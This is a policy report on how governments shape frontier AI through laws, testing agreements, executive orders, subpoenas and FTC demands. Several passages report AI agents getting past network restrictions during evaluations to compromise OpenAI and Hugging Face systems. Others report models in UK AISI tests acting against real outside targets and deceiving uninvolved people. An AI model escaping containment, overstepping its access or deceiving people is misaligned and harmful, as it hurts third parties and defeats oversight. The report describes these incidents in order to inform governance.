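# How governments can shape advanced AI: the tools of legislatures, executives, courts, expert agencies and foreign ministries

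## What governments can act on, and who holds which power

Governments can influence advanced artificial intelligence by passing laws, testing models, demanding records, licensing exports, spending money, hearing lawsuits and negotiating with other states. Most of these powers are older than the technology. A policy lever, or tool, is any power that a public body can use to change what AI developers do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so American institutions hold most of the powers that apply to them directly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that the leading Chinese models trailed the strongest American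 ones by about three to eight months in mid-2026.

### How a frontier model comes to exist

Before training starts, a developer needs chips, data centres with the electricity to run them, capital and skilled people. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by independent experts. A whole company's commitments are far larger. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

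Developers first collect, filter and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to give it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, which takes less computing and more human labour. They alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications, then combine it with other software, such as content filters and a chat interface, and release the product. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Monitoring and updates continue for as long as people use the system.

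| Point | What happens there | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few firms design and make the processors | License or refuse exports, subsidise factories |
| Data centres | Developers build or rent sites with large power supplies | Grant or refuse permits, set terms for electricity |
| Capital and people | Investors fund the work, researchers move between countries | Screen foreign investment, issue visas, give grants |
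| Training | The model learns from data | Attach duties to very large training runs, regulate the use of data |
| Testing | Developers look for dangerous abilities and faults | Run its own tests, demand the results |
| Release | The company sells access or publishes the weights | Set conditions, delay or restrict the release |
| Use | Customers run the system, the developer updates it | Require incident reports, hear lawsuits, decide what to buy |

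Some of these powers are exercised well below the national level. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Pre-training is the stage most exposed to policies on chips and data because it uses so much of both. Legislators can also set a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of operations in a training run. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses 10^26 operations as part of its definition of high-performance AI. The number of operations is a rough proxy for capability, and it is becoming less accurate because more of the recent gains have come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its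 predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of benchmarks, so a threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more powerful one, also makes controls on chips less effective. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

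A developer can also use a model inside the company without releasing it. Between May and July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered these incidents.

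### Five kinds of institution

Legislatures make laws and grant money. Only they can create a wholly new duty for companies, or a new agency to enforce it. Executives (presidents or cabinets, and their ministries) direct the agencies and use powers that a legislature has delegated to them. They can act within days, even to restrict a single model, but only within those delegated powers. A US executive order, for example, is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds the agencies, but it binds companies only through powers that a statute already grants.

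Courts decide disputes brought to them. A judge cannot open an inquiry into a frontier developer on her own initiative, but she can award damages against one and, through judicial review, set aside a government decision that exceeded the decision-maker's legal powers. Expert agencies have staff who can test a model or read a safety file, but their legal powers vary widely. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. Foreign ministries negotiate with other states, which matters because no domestic law can by itself bind a developer that stays wholly outside the country.

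A dispute over American state AI laws shows how these roles depend on one another. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one (preemption), but a president cannot do so by order alone. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump instead issued Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and made certain federal broadband money unavailable to any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous". The task force still needs judges to agree with it, and the funding condition has an effect only because Congress had already provided the money.

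The balance among the five differs from place to place. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the president and the agencies do much of the federal work under older laws, while the states supply many of the binding rules. From January 2027 a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress, with majorities that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In the EU the legislature acted first, with the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission and its AI Office share enforcement with national authorities. The UK has no such act and no general AI regulator. Existing regulators apply five non-statutory principles in their own fields, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. As of August 2026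 China had no single AI law, but its regulators had issued binding rules on synthetic media, generative AI services and labelling, and its legislature had added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. Prabhakar and colleagues judge that this arrangement allows targeted rules to be made quickly but makes the limits of the whole regime harder to see.

### Binding and voluntary measures

A measure is binding if a public body can enforce it against a company that objects, and voluntary if the company can decline or later withdraw without a legal penalty. In 2023, Corrigan, Flagg and Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguished three kinds of rule: statutes, which come from legislatures; regulations, which give detailed instructions for enforcing statutes; and standards, which are specifications for evaluating a product. A standard usually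 has no force until a statute or contract requires it.

A document's legal status is a poor guide to how much it affects companies. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, is a statute, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for companies. It lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose non-compliance. Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, yet they give companies practical operational guidance, and officials can update them faster than a law. The EU combines both forms, with a voluntary Code of Practice meant to help providers show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

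Contracts fall between voluntary commitments and laws, because a company chooses whether to sign one but must then do what it says. Rosenbacke and colleagues arrange their proposals for controlling frontier AI in that order. A developer would first publish who can stop a system, then sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, and finally a law would keep the arrangement in place. They note that outside evaluators today can examine systems and give warnings but cannot stop them.

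### Five tests of a tool

Whether a tool works depends on legal authority, information, speed, leverage over the company and durability. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly conclude that the people inside and outside a company who must be able to halt an AI system need information, authority, independence and time.

A government body has authority to act if the law gives it that power and a court would agree. In 1977 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, told Fred Weingarten, who directed computer research at the National Science Foundation, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over cryptography research. Weingarten challenged the claim and the NSA backed down, as Fischer, Leung and colleagues recount in *AI Policy Levers* (2021). The foundation still agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals on cryptography.

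A body also has to learn enough, early enough, to act. Inspections at release miss models that companies run only internally, which policymakers know especially little about, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even insiders can be slow to recognise a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

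Federal lawmaking in the United States has so far been too slow for AI. At a panel in December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a bill that would block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Researchers had estimated that the length of software task an AI agent can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks about 35 times longer after three years.

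A government has leverage when it can make refusal worse for the other party than compliance. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so a signatory that abandons it risks little more than embarrassment. Governments can lack leverage even when rules are binding. Export controls usually work less well without allies, because the buyer can turn to another supplier, and a company under pressure may sue or threaten to move abroad. A government may also have less leverage over a company whose products its own departments rely on.

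The standard example of a tool that did not last is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It set reporting requirements for frontier developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and a further order told agencies to revise or rescind the policies made under it. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), survived the same change of government intact. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the failures and governance of AI agents, the framework predated the Biden order and its status never depended on it. A binding rule is therefore not necessarily more durable than a voluntary one. Tools that governments can adopt quickly, however, are often easy to reverse, as with an executive order that a president signs in a day and a successor can revoke just as fast.

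### Two earlier maps of the levers

In March 2021, Fischer and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford published the first of two inventories. It lists ten levers that the US government might use under existing law to shape AI for national security purposes, ranked by how likely the government was to use them for those purposes.

| Rank | Lever | Main holders | Likelihood, as judged in 2021 |
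|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal research funding | White House science and budget offices, funding agencies | Already in use, further use likely |
| 2 | Foreign investment restrictions | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, president | Already in use, further use likely |
| 3 | Export controls | President, Commerce and other departments | Already in use, further use likely |
| 4 | Visa vetting | Homeland Security, State | In limited use, more plausible |
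| 5 | Expanded visa pathways | Homeland Security, State | Major reform unlikely, small changes depend on politics |
| 6 | Secrecy orders on patent applications | Patent office, defence agencies, president | Perhaps in isolated use, extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
| 7 | Screening of research papers before publication | National Science Foundation, Defense, NSA | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
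| 8 | Defense Production Act | President, Commerce, Defense | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| 9 | Antitrust enforcement | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, private litigants, Supreme Court | Unlikely for directly security-related ends |
| 10 | "Born secret" doctrine | Energy Department for nuclear work, probably another body for AI | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |

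The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. The "born secret" doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information relevant to making nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists.

The order reflects the judgement of the researchers, who consulted experts but called their inferences "necessarily somewhat subjective". It depends largely on how well each lever could be justified on national security grounds. The researchers expected a crisis to make available tools that would be too politically difficult to use in normal times. They also thought Cold War instruments would fit AI badly, partly because private companies led the research and partly because AI researchers published so openly. The second reason has since weakened. By February 2026, the public and policymakers knew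 little about how developers built and safeguarded most of the advanced models.

The ranking by Fischer and colleagues does not cover diplomacy, informal pressure or any power that would need a new law. They named standards for testing and evaluation only as a subject for later research.

CSET drew a wider map in 2023, of fifteen levers for technology policy in general. Nine are direct:

- competition policy
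- controls, such as export controls and sanctions
- funding and investment
- immigration policy
- infrastructure
- procurement
- statutes, regulations and standards
- taxes and trade
- workforce development

Six more are enabling levers, which strengthen or steer the direct ones. International coalitions, place-based programmes, information sharing and convening amplify other measures. Research, analysis and intelligence help officials plan and monitor, as does managing policies as a diversified portfolio. Corrigan, Flagg and Murdick matched each direct lever to three goals: driving innovation, slowing adversaries and promoting safe deployment. Only procurement and taxes and trade matched all three. They did not rank the levers by likelihood. Their list allows for new statutes, which the 2021 ranking excluded, but neither has a separate entry for governments testing frontier models. The closest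 item on their list is benchmarking, an example under research and analysis.

### What kind of evidence exists

The evidence on these tools consists of case histories, legal texts and official records. There are no controlled comparisons, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one, because there are few frontier developers, most are subject to the same national government, and several tools often affect them in the same months. Comparative studies tend to examine only the legal and policy texts. Prabhakar and colleagues, for instance, designed a method for scoring the policies of eight jurisdictions, and they state that it covers what the policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

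A good case history can show who acted, under which power, and what the company did next. Whether the company would have done the same anyway is usually a matter of judgement. The company's own explanation is weak evidence, because it knows regulators will read it.

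## Testing models and securing promises by agreement with developers

CAISI and UK AISI have no legal right to see a frontier model, so they test by agreement with its developer. In 2026 the Trump administration extended this approach, asking companies to submit their most capable models for review before release and to accept outside auditors. Officials can set up such agreements in weeks and use them to get information they often could not demand by law. But a company can refuse, so its cooperation depends a lot on what else the government could do to it.

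### How a test by agreement works

The process starts with a written agreement between the developer and the testing body. CAISI announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

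The two sides also have to agree on what access the testers get. A commercial model normally has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block them. Testing with the safeguards on shows how the product behaves, while weakening or removing them shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing with reduced safeguards, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests take place in classified environments, which should let staff use secret material.

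The simplest kind of test is a fixed set of questions. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because models can learn a widely distributed test and then score well without becoming more capable.

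Agents are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, points out that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and so missed errors it made on the way. The US government still has no standard process for testing how safely agents operate, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

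The testers then write up their findings, usually for a few readers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to a figure that Signal and Syntax attributes to NIST. Outsiders can judge only those that CAISI or a developer chose to publish.

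If a test result is bad, neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order the developer to do anything. The developer can strengthen its safeguards, offer the model to fewer customers, postpone the release or release the model anyway. The testers can only try to persuade the developer or warn officials who have legal powers.

### A UK AISI result from July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test environment, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Some actions involved deceiving people who had no part in the test. The institute said that the 19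 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. Its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

The result shows that both models could act against real targets that nobody had authorised, which would be hard to learn from a company's documents. The split of 17 to 2 is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model, because a single behaviour could account for many of the actions and a count of actions does not measure how often either model strayed. The result is also a poor guide to the products that customers use, because the institute had turned off some of their protections.

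The episode also showed a drawback of this kind of access, which is that a government body that runs a model without its usual safeguards becomes responsible for containing it. UK AISI has since begun building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch similar behaviour earlier.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of government networks and other critical systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

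1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may approach the government to find out whether a model under development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections apply.
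4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get early access partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

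Companies can withhold their models from the government under these terms, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The agency could presumably test a withheld model once it was on sale.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in another area, such as biology. The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps. Trump left the definition of a covered model to the agencies and relied on money that Congress had already provided. It was unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark, and whether the review would last long enough to find the risks.

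### The framework that the White House kept private

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at the White House to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Companies had earlier received a draft and sent back edits. Officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final text, so even the companies involved were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. The White House had not released the framework by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

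Outsiders therefore know the contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the presentation, cites them as saying that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One person said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

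The government keeps a submitted model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and several officials share the review. The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the 30 days, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own employees. If he is right, the review would briefly restrict the internal use of unreleased models, which rules tied to release do not cover. But the restriction would come late, because officials asked companies to send models as close to launch as possible, and by then a company could have been using an earlier version internally for months.

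The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never going to suit Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Another person said companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", a motive Chinese developers lack. This explains the omission of Chinese open models better than the omission of American ones. Some people working on open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look "government-approved".

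The final text also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems weeks earlier. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices that the three agencies issued in October for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and all of them are voluntary, including notifying the government.

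### Whether this is licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until the government permits it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now has such a system for frontier models. Its evidence is what officials did in the weeks after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given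 a "green light" for the model's broad release. On this reading, OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

The framework's incentives also encourage developers to take part. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir explains that the government helps to choose who gets early access, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage. The benchmark is secret, so developers have to ask to find out whether their models are covered. Like critics on the left, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "de facto licensing regime", in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

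Companies may still decline. Trump cited no statute that would support a compulsory permit, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block one. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. According to Semafor, people in the industry expect that some companies may stay out simply because nobody has told them what the framework contains. hightechir also considers the possibility that the scheme becomes irrelevant.

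The legal reply seems right about formal permits, but when a company agrees to an informal request, there may be no order for a court to set aside. OpenAI complied even though, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), it said it did not believe this kind of access process should become the "long-term default". The GPT-5.6 case is fairly good evidence that a request changed a launch, since Altman had little reason to annoy officials by inventing an earlier plan. The broad release was delayed by about 12 days. The case is weaker evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until August. If a developer refused a review and released its model anyway, the government's response would settle much of the dispute.

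### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he has ordered agencies to use it, so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, did not sign the accord.

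In the accord, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, AP reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company would not break the law by dismissing its auditor. The administration has not specified how it will monitor whether companies keep such promises, according to Head Topics. Several bills and statutes would make audits compulsory.

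On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027), the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks and other failures, and how they could use their existing powers to respond better.

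The Force can advise the president and settle disputes between departments, but Trump's announcement gave it no new power over companies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The White House may extend the Force's work beyond the 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

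The clearest step since then came on 5 November, when the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton. The unit will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The announcement does not make the unit responsible for checking whether the six companies keep their promises.

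### How long voluntary promises last

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and no public body could hold it to the earlier one. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence against relying on such pledges, because Anthropic abandoned the promise where keeping it would have hurt the company most. A company that pauses alone may lose its position to a rival that made no promise.

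Promises to give testers access have fared better. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were made under the Biden administration and remained in place after the change of president, although the new administration rewrote them. Giving testers access is a much smaller burden on a developer than stopping work, and the developer gets a free evaluation in return.

In September 2026 some companies offered to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. It is unclear whether either company has yet admitted one. The offers show that leading developers will still volunteer for closer scrutiny, even in the year that one of them abandoned a more demanding promise. It is too early to know whether the scrutiny will last.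 An embedded evaluator could see models that the company uses internally and never submits for review. But Rosenbacke and colleagues found that outside evaluators today have no power to halt the work, and unless the terms grant that power, an embedded evaluator could only report what they saw.

### Agreements against the five tests

Agreements need little legal authority, since a government can ask for anything that a company is free to give. Testing can produce excellent information, as it did for UK AISI, because testers work with the model itself. The information is also selective, because the developer decides which models to submit and the American framework gives preference to finished ones.

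The main strength of this approach is speed. Officials turned Executive Order 14409 into a working framework in about two months, and OpenAI changed a launch without any new rule.

The government's side of these agreements is not durable either. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST in charge. Its budget is $10 million a year, well below that of UK AISI. According to Head Topics, it has published none of its regular safety assessments since August, and its staff now report informally to the White House. The centre is still working, and contributed to both DualChem and the October incident practices. But even if a developer kept every promise in its agreement, CAISI could have too few staff to use the access.

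The arrangements differ most in how much leverage they give governments over developers. The accord gives almost none. UK AISI can't impose sanctions either, yet developers cooperate with it, perhaps because they value its expertise or hope to head off stricter rules. Similarly, hightechir cites a Council on Foreign Relations prediction that American companies will probably join the framework "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". That motive weakens if companies stop expecting a law. OpenAI faced a much more immediate threat when it received the request over GPT-5.6, because the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a competitor's models off the market.

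A threat of that kind makes a voluntary system effective but also easier to abuse. Officials can use it to obtain concessions unrelated to safety, and if the framework is secret, outsiders have no standard by which to object. The threat's strength also depends on whether the power behind it would survive a court challenge.

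## Investigating companies: hearings, subpoenas and orders for records

A developer that agrees to tests still decides what the testers see. Officials who want records it would rather not share, such as internal logs or engineers' messages during an incident, need either the legal power to demand them or an insider who provides them. In the United States, congressional committees and some agencies have had such powers for decades. In the EU, the AI Office can request information from providers of general-purpose models. Yet most of what the public learned in 2026 about AI agents breaking into outside systems came from the companies involved.

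### Congressional subpoenas

A committee inquiry usually starts with a letter from the chair asking for documents and answers by a certain date. A company that misses the date breaks no law. If the reply is inadequate, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Members of the minority party cannot issue one on their own, so if a company refuses their requests, they can do little except publicize the refusal.

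The Supreme Court requires congressional inquiries to serve a legislative purpose. Congress can easily show one for AI, since it has many AI bills before it. A company cannot withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, although executives can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them personally.

If a company defies a subpoena, the committee can't enforce it alone. The full House or Senate can vote to hold the responsible person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. A conviction carries one to twelve months in jail, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. In 2022 they charged Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, though the House had voted to hold both in contempt. The chamber can also sue for a court order. A lawsuit doesn't depend on the president's appointees,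 but it takes longer.

The case of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, shows how long it can take to enforce a congressional subpoena. A Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the company's chief executive for documents in October 2015, and he refused to produce them. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena in court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. By then ten months had passed since the subpoena, enough time for a frontier AI developer to release several new models.

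### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to file reports for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. When it does suspect a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

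In January 2024 the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* that the agency's chair, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether these partnerships gave dominant firms undue influence or privileged access. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to provide their investment agreements and explain the reasoning behind them and their effect on decisions about new products. FTC staff published their findings in January 2025. The study covered competition, but the FTC could also use Section 6(b) to study how developers handle safety incidents.

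The agency's 2026 inquiry does concern safety. On 30 September a senior official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies for unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened it during the summer. On 14 October the agency sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency planned to seek testimony from top executives and to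 send demands to other companies later.

The FTC's authority here comes from consumer law, which is a poor fit for these incidents. When a developer's agents break into another company's systems, it is not obvious which consumer the developer has deceived or injured. The FTC would probably have its clearest case if a company's records contradicted its public claims about its safeguards, which may be why the agency asked for marketing materials. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a broader view, suggesting in September that a developer should be held responsible for the damage if agents it assigned to a security test end up hacking someone, according to The News International.

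Ferguson also belongs to the president's Super Intelligence Force. Trump has called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX", so the inquiry may depend on how much independence the White House allows Ferguson.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Subpoenas usually come after officials have heard that something went wrong. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden tried to get information without waiting for a sign of trouble. He told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and report the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location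 and computing power.

Biden relied on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from businesses to assess whether industry can meet national defence needs. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics argued that Congress had meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity and that a standing duty to report safety tests exceeded it. The order ended before a court could settle the question.

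The Commerce Department had begun collecting information by early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later president could restore the reporting duty with a new order under Section 705, as long as Congress has periodically renewed that power.

The order would have helped only partly with the incidents of 2026. It covered training plans, security and test results but did not separately require prompt reporting of incidents. A quarterly report on events in June might have reached officials in July or later.

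### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI security evaluation and were supposed to have no access to the internet.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 9 |
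| 24 August | Deadline set by House members for OpenAI's incident logs | 44 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | 46 |
| 31 August | OpenAI gives the House members some of the logs | 51 |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | 60 |
| 1 October | Hawley's deadline for answers and documents | 82 |
| 14 October | The FTC sends its compulsory demands | 95 |

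The victim and the developer acted fastest. Congress opened a formal investigation about two months after the attack, and the only compulsory demand in this case came more than a month after that. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026) described the company as delaying the House members' oversight. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

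The outside reports came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. Their findings were detailed and embarrassing for OpenAI. But the researchers mainly examined the period from 7 to 13 July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation or determine when the company learned what its agents were doing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

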